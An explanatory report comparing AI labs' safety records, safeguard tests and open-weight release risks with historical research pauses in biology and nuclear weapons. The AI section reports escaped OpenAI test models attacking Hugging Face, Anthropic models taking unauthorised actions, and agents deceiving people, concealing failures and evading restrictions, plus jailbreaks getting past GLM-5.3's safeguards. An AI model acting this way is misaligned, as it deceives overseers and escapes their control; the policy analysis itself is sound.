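The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Overall scores use a scale on which an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. The risk assessment category covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders before release, and the current harms category covers safety benchmarks, safeguards and the company's record of incidents.

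| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

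If Anthropic paused alone, customers who moved to OpenAI or Google would be using models from a slightly less careful company, by these grades. Those who moved to xAI would be using models from a developer that scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba. If all US labs paused and customers moved from the three leaders to Chinese developers, the drop would be larger, at least a full grade. The claim that rivals are less careful is therefore mostly true of Chinese labs, but also of some American ones.

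The grades partly measure openness, because the institute relied mainly on public documents. It acknowledged that secrecy is hard to tell from poor practice. Zhipu answered its survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The panel included Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter; David Krueger, who has campaigned for a pause; and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Moonshot was not among the nine companies graded.

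Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published risk frameworks, but Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not. A framework does not guarantee restraint, however. The reviewers criticised the first four companies for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause, and considered xAI's danger thresholds effectively non-binding because no one has clear authority to enforce them.

Testing at the leading labs also has gaps. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. No company ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none obtained an independent review of its safety tests. The reviewers still found far more to assess at the three leaders than at the Chinese companies. They credited Zhipu with some safety research and preparations for incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing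 how often its models misbehave.

### How well the safeguards work

The US and UK governments have tested some Chinese models directly instead of relying on what companies publish. The results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and CAISI's earlier assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out cyberattacks. K3 was less capable than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models, tested with their makers' outer safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the program under attack, while the best models did so about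 20 times.

GLM-5.2 had mixed results in CAISI's tests. It refused most openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks that had no obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than American ones. It also seemed harder to hijack through a planted email or document than other Chinese open-weight models.

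Its successor, GLM-5.3, was more capable and still easy to misuse. Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude, Anthropic's own model. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

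Strict safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's escaped test models in July, commercial American models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. According to Schaefer, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Some customers might therefore switch to a less restricted model because they need one, not only because it is cheaper.

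### Incidents at the more careful labs

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a high safety grade doesn't guarantee safe conduct. OpenAI has the second-highest score in the Index, and Anthropic, which has the highest, had to pause some of its own training after its models took unauthorised actions. The Straits Times cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations in which AI agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. But there was no evidence that those agents had escaped their operators' control, whereas agents at American companies had.

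This doesn't show that Chinese labs keep better control of their models. American labs run more capable agents, and they may look harder for misbehaviour and disclose more of it. A Chinese lab with less monitoring could have had similar incidents without noticing. The evidence does mean that moving work away from OpenAI or Anthropic would not necessarily move it away from the company most likely to lose control of a model soon. A rival could have weaker safeguards against misuse and still pose less danger of an escape because its models are less able to break out.

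### What Chinese law requires

Chinese labs must meet legal requirements before they can offer a chatbot to the public. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers whose services could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures also forbid content that endangers national security or undermines the socialist system. They do not cover models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't apply when a lab trains and tests a dangerous model internally.

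Many Western observers worry about what China's official checks appear to omit. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion recorded the week Kimi K3 launched, three of the newsletter's writers disagreed about how much this matters. Aqib Zakaria did not think Chinese regulators test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he saw no system for catching an unusually dangerous model before release. Irene Zhang agreed that the written rules leave out such tests, but she thought the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, is probably in close contact with the labs and knows roughly what their models can do.

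Lily Ottinger spoke to AI researchers in China and got the impression that their labs make models only as safe as the law requires, because they are short of compute. If she is right, the labs don't test for risks that the law doesn't cover.

The K3 release did not settle the disagreement. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Days after the launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China should encourage open-source development and always keep AI under human control. On 23 July the British and American institutes published their finding that K3's safeguards had not prevented attempted cyberattacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then released the weights anyway. Chinese regulators may not have checked for this danger, or may have judged it acceptable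 because K3 was well behind the best American models.

Zhipu was more cautious in August. It delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, much as American labs do. This is some evidence against Ottinger's impression. But Zhipu planned to wait only two weeks, while Anthropic was still limiting its Mythos models to vetted organisations in August, and Anthropic's researchers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

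Beijing may tighten the rules. Schaefer discussed reports that the Ministry of Commerce was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on AI, possibly including model weights. She guessed that the government would let companies offer new models online immediately but require a strict security review before they published the weights. Such a rule would make Chinese developers more careful and their newest models less available to American customers. Both effects would weaken the argument that a US pause would shift work to less careful foreign competitors.

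### Releases that nobody can recall

The difference in care matters more for open-weight models, because their developers cannot correct a mistake after release. If a closed model proves dangerous, the company can withdraw it or block a particular use the same day. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. No government could have suspended Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it.

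The developer also cannot control what users do to its safeguards. The House chairs estimate that someone with GLM-5.3's weights could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu's checks on users protect its own online service, but not copies on other people's machines. The UK institute warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

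The largest models are too big for most people to run themselves. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, and Zakaria relayed an estimate that running it takes about a dozen specialised chips and a couple of million dollars. Most individual criminals can't afford that, but governments and well-funded gangs can, and anyone can rent access from a company that hosts the model. Smaller models take far less hardware and money to run. The House chairs cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model.

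This danger depends only partly on where American customers go. Moonshot and Zhipu publish their models' weights, and criminals can download them, whether or not Airbnb uses the models. Extra American customers would add to the risk mainly if their money or attention helped Chinese labs build stronger models sooner. An advantage for customers of running a downloaded copy is that they need not send their data to a company in China.

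The House chairs' main answer to dependence on China is a national programme to build American open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also wants the government to prioritise safer open-weight models. A pause on models more capable than today's would leave room for such a programme, because many of the companies that chose Qwen or Kimi do not need a frontier model for the work they use them for. The programme could keep customers with American suppliers during a pause. But nobody could withdraw an American open-weight model after its release either, so it would have to be safe enough to publish permanently.

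## Two pauses in American biology: recombinant DNA and stem cells

American biologists have twice held back from promising research that laboratories abroad were free to pursue. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they better understood the dangers. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, because obtaining the cells destroys embryos. Historians and economists have since traced where much of the work went in both cases.

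### The 1974 deferral

Gene splicing, also called recombinant DNA, joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had a simple way to do it. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. They put the joined DNA into the bacterium E. coli, which copied it as it multiplied. Some strains of E. coli live in the human gut. If one of these strains acquired genes from a cancer virus, or resistance to more antibiotics, it might spread among people before anyone knew whether it was harmful.

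*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into E. coli. In 1971 a scientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg postponed putting the hybrid into E. coli. Two years later, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into gene splicing, and the Academy gave Berg the job.

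In a letter published in the journal Science on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) that might give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

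They asked scientists only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on possible risks with little data, and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

The moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation became known. That is still striking, because the request had no legal force and scientists in the field competed fiercely.

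Few people could have broken the moratorium. Most molecular biologists worked in the United States, and the 11 people who signed the letter included Boyer and Cohen, the inventors of the main technique. They gave up experiments they could have done before almost anyone else. Britain had about half a dozen highly productive laboratories, and France had a few centres, the best known at the Pasteur Institute in Paris.

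Many of these laboratories also depended on the same funders. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of the American work and gave grants to some European laboratories, including two of the most famous at the Pasteur Institute. The Medical Research Council, which supported most of the leading British groups, set up a working party to decide how Britain should respond to the letter. A scientist who ignored the request would have risked offending these funders.

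Breaking the moratorium in secret would also have brought little reward. Biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing the evidence in a journal, where others can check it, so a violator would have had to reveal the violation to claim the result. There was also no product to race for. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), a summary of the meeting that followed, noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. An AI company, by contrast, can sell access to a model without revealing how it was trained.

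The need to publish may have mattered more than good intentions. In the same period, NIH shared possibly dangerous hybrid viruses with outside researchers who agreed in writing to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke the agreement. Readers of their papers could not have seen how they handled the samples.

The moratorium's short length also helped. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to wait until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the new DNA from spreading. This condition set no end date, but the letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975. Scientists who complied therefore knew roughly when to expect a decision, and a rival who cheated would have gained only a few months.

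### The Asilomar meeting

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 Americans attended, along with some 60 scientists from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. They discussed two kinds of protection: physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment, which uses bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive if they escape.

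Support for the moratorium was already weakening. James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for it to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. On the last morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards, though they still wanted to hold back some experiments. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement. A moratorium of several years might have been much harder to sustain.

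The strict deferral thus lasted seven months. The economist Scott Stern, in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995), describes a longer, two-year moratorium that ended when NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Between Asilomar and the release of those guidelines, American laboratories with federal funding worked under interim rules that an NIH committee had adopted the day after Asilomar.

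During the wait, groups at Harvard and Cambridge found much faster ways to sequence DNA, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built an artificial gene from chemicals. That gene took 24 researchers nine years, but chemists soon learned to make genes far more quickly, which mattered a great deal once the new rules were in force.

### The race to make insulin

The 1976 guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required little beyond normal laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory. Scientists working with rat genes had to change their clothes and work in a laboratory with contained air and monitored waste. Work with natural human genes required P4, and very few laboratories qualified. The guidelines were a condition of federal funding, so they bound universities, but a private company that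 took no federal money had no legal duty to follow them.

Three groups were trying to get bacteria to make insulin, which people with diabetes then got from pigs and cattle. The teams at Harvard and UCSF started with natural genetic material. They extracted messenger RNA, a cell's working copy of a gene, and used an enzyme to turn it back into DNA. This taught them a good deal about how genes work. The third group was Genentech, which Boyer had just founded with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson. It paid chemists at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, to assemble the gene from chemicals.

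Stern explains that the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA. Genentech could therefore do its cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco with minimal precautions. Being a private company would not have exempted all its work from the guidelines, because some of its early experiments took place in Boyer's university laboratory. NIH had also turned down the chemists' request for money to make a simpler human hormone, somatostatin, as a first step. Genentech paid for that work, and the team succeeded in August 1977. On 24 August 1978 it obtained human insulin from bacteria.

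In January 1977, early in its race with Harvard to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria, the UCSF team broke the rules by using a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but not yet certified. William Rutter, one of the laboratory heads, stopped the work when he found out but did not formally report the breach. The team repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid and published that result. The journal Science exposed the breach a few months later. The breach may have been an honest mistake, and the team gained little from it because it could not publish the first result.

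Harvard's experiments moved twice because of the rules. Its P3 laboratory was unfinished, so Walter Gilbert's group used one at MIT for a year, as The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported. In July 1978, the group produced rat proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, in bacteria. The group needed a P4 laboratory to work on the human insulin gene, so Biogen, a new biotechnology company that Gilbert advised, arranged and paid for it to spend a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre known for its work on biological weapons.

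The trip failed. In DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert explains that the group planned to copy the gene from a human tumour that made insulin and to identify it with a piece of the rat gene. But some dried rat DNA had apparently got into the human material during preparations for the trip, so the group ended up with the rat gene again. The drug company Eli Lilly arranged for Alex Ullrich of UCSF to work at its site in France, but his materials were also contaminated on the journey.

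American rules clearly sent both experiments abroad, but not obviously to less careful places. The Harvard Crimson (October 1978) said that the Harvard group had to go to Britain because regulations there were less stringent. Yet Porton Down was one of the few laboratories secure enough for such work. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls that the staff could sterilise the entire laboratory if an alarm went off. The move to France fits the objection better, since Stern describes French containment rules as slightly laxer.

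Genentech's freedom from the rules did not necessarily make its work more dangerous. The guidelines strictly limited work with mammalian DNA partly out of fear that it might carry unknown viruses into bacteria. A gene assembled from chemicals contains only the sequence that the chemists chose. Exempting such genes pushed commercial work towards a method that avoided part of the original danger. A limit on one way of training AI models could similarly move work to another method, but that method might be more dangerous.

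The universities might have lost the race even without the rules. Stern points out that Genentech had nearly finished by the time Harvard began serious work on human insulin. Harvard's method was not designed for high yields, and the group had no reliable way to extract the insulin. Genentech also had a single aim, while the universities were training students and studying how genes work. Ullrich and a colleague later left UCSF for Genentech, but mainly because of quarrels over credit, patents and support.

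The experiments did not stay abroad for long. According to Fredrickson, the Asilomar restrictions began to loosen substantially at the end of 1978. Stern reports that the university groups' continuing research led to the isolation of the human insulin gene in late 1979. Eli Lilly began selling Genentech's insulin in 1983. Fifteen years after Asilomar, none of the accidents the scientists had feared had occurred.

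### The limit on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, so they are useful for studying disease and may help treat it. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, because Congress had banned federal funding for research that created or destroyed embryos. A laboratory can keep the cells from one embryo multiplying for years as what scientists call a cell line.

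In August 2000 NIH said it could fund research on existing stem cell lines, and it invited proposals. The Bush administration put the proposals on hold. On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could support research on lines that already existed but not on any created later. States, companies and donors could still pay for research on new lines. The limit lasted until March 2009.

This did not ban research on human embryonic stem cells or cut its funding, since NIH had not yet paid for any. But it offered less than scientists had expected and was awkward to work with. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, which made them less useful for treatment. Researchers with federal grants who also wanted to study new lines had to set up a separate laboratory with separate funding.

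### How far American output fell

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much research the United States lost because of the policy. They used difference-in-differences, like the economists who studied Italy's ChatGPT ban, and compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had helped pioneer both fields in 1998, and both were fashionable, but RNA interference faced no special funding rule. The techniques were also so different that researchers could not easily switch from one to the other.

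The economists took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. For each year up to 2007, they counted how many later papers cited them and noted whether the contact author worked in the United States. Their estimate works roughly as follows:

1. Let S be the number of American papers for every foreign paper that built on the stem-cell research, and R the same ratio for RNA interference.
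2. Divide S after the policy by S before it, and do the same for R.
3. Divide the first result by the second. A final figure of 1 means that the policy made no difference to America's relative output.

For example, suppose both ratios were 1 before the policy. If S fell to 0.4 while R stayed at 1, the result would be 0.4, a shortfall of 60%. The full statistical model also adjusts for the age of each paper and for how often scientists usually cited it.

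American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The worst year was 2003, when output was 40% of the expected level. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, though by 2007 the gap was no longer detectable. The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely soon after 2003, but other American institutions had not fully recovered by the end of the study.

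The fall in 2001 is harder to blame on the policy. Papers take six months to a year to appear, so most of the work published that year began before Bush's announcement. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the presidential election. They count papers that cite stem-cell research, and some of these may be reviews or studies of other cells.

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, looked only at papers whose authors had themselves used or created human embryonic stem cells. They found 132 published between November 1998 and the end of 2004. They rated the journals for 108 of the papers, all from 2002 to 2004. Americans working without foreign partners wrote 32 of these, scientists abroad wrote 53, and international teams wrote 23. The gap after 2002 was statistically significant.

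Owen-Smith and McCormick warned that the United States was falling behind, but some of their findings were more encouraging. American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and new American institutions were entering the field about as fast as foreign ones. Foreign scientists also produced most of their work without the forbidden lines. Only 19 of the 132 papers used or described lines that NIH had not approved, and more than half relied entirely on the Wisconsin lines, which Americans could study with federal money. The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Spin* (2006) accused Owen-Smith and McCormick of presenting their results so as to discredit Bush's policy.

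Over a longer period, the American shortfall may disappear. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share in other stem-cell research. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on total American output.

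This is broadly compatible with the finding of a sharp early fall. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a total for the whole period mostly reflects the years after American output had begun to recover. A delay of two or three years can be invisible in such a total even if it mattered at the time.

The method of counting may also matter. Vakili and colleagues credit a paper to every country where one of its authors works. Another study, which Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* summarises, credits each paper only to the lead scientist's country. By that measure, Americans produced 36% of papers on human embryonic stem cells and 47% of those on RNA interference. The ratio of American to foreign papers was therefore 37% lower for stem cells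 (0.56) than for RNA interference (0.89). Americans may have contributed to as many stem-cell papers as expected but led fewer of them. Levine (2008) notes that the first two studies to compare American stem-cell output with suitable controls both found the United States lagging.

The recovery may not have lasted. DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues (2012) found in *The race is on* that American publication was slowing relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010, and fell in 2010. President Barack Obama lifted the limit during that period, too late to affect many of those papers.

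### Research that moved abroad

These studies measure American output relative to foreign output, and none of them followed individual scientists or projects across borders. Relative output can fall because Americans do less or because foreigners do more. Only foreign growth that the American policy caused counts as displacement.

The policy probably caused some of it. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people in China, India and Brazil described the field as an opportunity because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue it. They also cite an estimate that, between 2002 and 2005, countries with permissive rules put unusual effort into creating new cell lines, work that American federal money could not support. But Britain, Israel and Singapore had their own reasons to invest, and China's science was growing quickly in many fields.

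American scientists also worked through foreign partners, so part of the work moved abroad with Americans still involved. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a co-author abroad. From 2002 to 2010, American scientists in this field worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. Furman and colleagues found that papers by international teams fell only in 2001, while papers by purely American teams did worse for longer.

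There is little evidence on whether the foreign laboratories were less careful. The field's worst scandal happened in South Korea, where Hwang Woo-suk published two celebrated papers in Science that the journal retracted for fraud in 2006, but one dishonest team is weak evidence about the others. The American limit concerned embryos, not laboratory safety, and the competence of foreign scientists made no difference to people who objected to destroying embryos. The policy kept federal money out of such work but did not stop it. By 2004 researchers had used 44 newly created lines that were ineligible for federal funding.

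### Money from states and donors

Much of the American research continued with money from other sources. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly equalled public funding in the years after the announcement. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. By comparison, the federal government spent about $24 million on all human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005. Several other universities, including Stanford and Johns Hopkins, received private pledges of more than $10 million each.

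States offered larger sums but were slower to pay them out. California committed $3 billion, which Science 2.0 criticised as a rushed response to a policy that opponents wrongly called a ban. Legal challenges delayed the programme. New Jersey became the first state to distribute research grants, in December 2005. Even in 2007, only a small part of the money states had approved had reached scientists as grants. Vakili and colleagues put state support that year at $250 million. NIH spent $88 million on the field in 2008.

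State grants therefore cannot explain why American output began to recover in 2004. Donors and foreign partners are more likely causes, and they would also explain why the richest universities recovered first. State funding seems to have mattered later. Around 2007, publications rose quickly in the states that had begun funding early and fell in those that offered no funding. California eventually accounted for 30% of American papers and Massachusetts for 12%. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because both states were already strong in biology.

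*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in *The Scientist*, argued that Bush's policy had increased total funding by provoking states, companies and donors to act. This may be true, but nobody knows how much the federal government would have spent without the limit. Private and state funders could replace federal money only because the amounts were small. NIH spent more than ten times as much on stem-cell research of all kinds.

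### Research that did not happen

Some scientists did less stem cell research. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told The Scientist for its article *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field. Raising private money and setting up a separate laboratory took time and resources from his other work.

The loss was probably greatest at universities without rich donors. Furman and colleagues estimate an average shortfall of 46% at institutions outside the top 25, compared with 33% at the leading universities. Their figures cannot be used to measure how much of the missing research was done by others. Some scientists probably switched to animal or adult stem cells, which the policy did not restrict. When Furman and colleagues used those fields as the comparison, the only clear American shortfall was in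 2002 and 2003, as would be expected if the policy also affected research on other stem cells.

The limit seems to have prevented little of the research it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that American scientists' share of work creating new stem cell lines was about 6% lower than their performance in the rest of the field would suggest. This work made up less than a tenth of all papers on human embryonic stem cells.

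Stricter rules in other countries had more effect. Vakili and colleagues identified ten restrictive countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, most of which made at least some of this research illegal. Those countries produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells in the same period. Different moral attitudes may account for part of the gap, but scientists cannot use private funding to get around a legal ban. A law that made every American AI lab pause would be more like those bans than like Bush's policy. Less of the work could continue at home, so foreign laboratories would matter more.

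## Weapons restraint towards the Soviet Union

Biologists could read their foreign rivals' published work, but the Soviet Union hid its weapons programmes, so American leaders considering restraint during the Cold War had to guess how it would respond. They went ahead with the hydrogen bomb in 1950, stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from 1958, and gave up biological weapons in 1969. Soviet documents and witnesses have since revealed a good deal about what Moscow was doing each time.

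### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly. That bomb, like the ones the United States had dropped on Japan, worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, which would also use fusion, the joining of light atoms. The physicist Edward Teller had argued for one for years. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, wrote that the Super could obliterate 100 or more square miles.

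The commission asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The committee reported on 30 October that none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they opposed building it because its power had no natural limit and because using it would mean choosing to kill civilians in vast numbers. They supported other nuclear weapons work, and asked for more bomb material, more battlefield weapons and research on using a little fusion fuel to boost fission bombs.

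The members disagreed about whether a promise not to build the Super should be conditional. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted it to be unconditional, partly to set an example. They were not certain that the Soviet Union could build one within a decade, and doubted that an American programme would deter it from trying. They wrote that if the Soviet Union used such a weapon, the United States could retaliate comparably with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to call the weapon wrong on ethical grounds and invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspections.

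President Harry Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950 and directed the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. He could not be sure that Stalin would show similar restraint, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), which also quotes the chemist Harold Urey's warning that to lose the arms race on purpose "will be to lose our liberties". Four days earlier, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had signed a confession to passing nuclear secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. According to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), his case influenced a second directive six weeks later, which ordered an all-out programme.

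Nobody yet knew how to build the weapon. Within months, calculations at Los Alamos showed that Teller's design needed far too much tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and that the fusion reaction would probably die out anyway. Making a kilogram of tritium took reactor capacity that could have made plutonium for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better approach, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. The main tests that followed were:

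| Date | Country | Device | Explosive power (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first full test of the Teller-Ulam design | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake, a simpler mixture of fission and fusion | 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a version an aircraft could carry | 15 megatons |
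| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet bomb of the Teller-Ulam type | 1 megaton or more |

The Soviet Union tested a design like Mike's three years after the American test. Supporters of Truman's decision often said the gap was only ten months, counting from Mike to the Layer Cake, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) points out that these were different kinds of weapon.

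### York's case for waiting

Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which the government set up to compete with Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb. He nevertheless argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice. He also set out the reconstruction in a magazine article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

York assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In his alternative history, the United States doesn't develop the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs and tests King by November 1952. The Soviet Layer Cake then explodes in August 1953. American scientists detect it and see that it is partly a fusion weapon, and Washington starts a crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. York allowed 25 to 32 months for one that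 started in 1953, because scientists would have had much better computers, more theory and the results of the booster tests.

He considered two possible dates for the Soviet superbomb:

| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

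In the worst plausible case, the United States would have tested its superbomb between two months before the Soviet Union and five months after it. York thought such a gap would not have mattered. Countries usually need several years to get from a successful prototype to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. In the meantime, the country would have had King and a large stock of smaller bombs.

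York thought the Soviet superbomb would more likely have come later, because Soviet scientists would have had no American test to learn from. The Mike test showed them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to how it worked. Learning from the test in this way would have been a form of drafting, as when a Chinese lab uses methods that an American lab has already shown to work. York also saw a small chance of a much better outcome. If the superbomb had come a few years later, President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev might have agreed to limit it, because both took arms control more seriously than their predecessors had.

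### What the Soviet records show

York wrote without access to Soviet archives. Two decades later German Goncharov, a physicist who had worked on the first Soviet superbomb, published a history based largely on documents that foreign scholars could not see. Those documents support York on one important point. Goncharov explains in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that intelligence about American research first prompted Soviet interest in a superbomb in 1945. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over detailed documents, and that June the Soviet government ordered studies of whether such a weapon was feasible. By mid-1949 Soviet scientists had recommended further work, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the atomic project, put off any new decisions until the day of Truman's announcement. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that the government ordered its scientists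 to build the bomb on 26 February 1950.

Truman's decision therefore seems to have influenced when the Soviet Union committed itself to the weapon, but Stalin might have pursued it even if Truman had refused. Soviet physicists had been studying the problem for years, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, had thought of the Layer Cake design in autumn 1948. In December 1949, while Truman was still deciding, the Soviet weapons laboratory gave orders to recruit more theorists. The feasibility studies would probably have continued without an American programme, and the Layer Cake design proved workable.

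Sakharov had no doubt that Stalin would have gone ahead, and he dismissed the kind of agreement Fermi and Rabi wanted. He thought Soviet leaders would have seen an American renunciation as either a trick or stupidity, and would have pressed on to exploit it either way. He knew the programme from inside but was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is an informed judgment rather than a report of what Stalin intended. It is a strong objection to relying on a pledge, but a much weaker one to York, whose calculation already assumes that the Soviet Union would not reciprocate.

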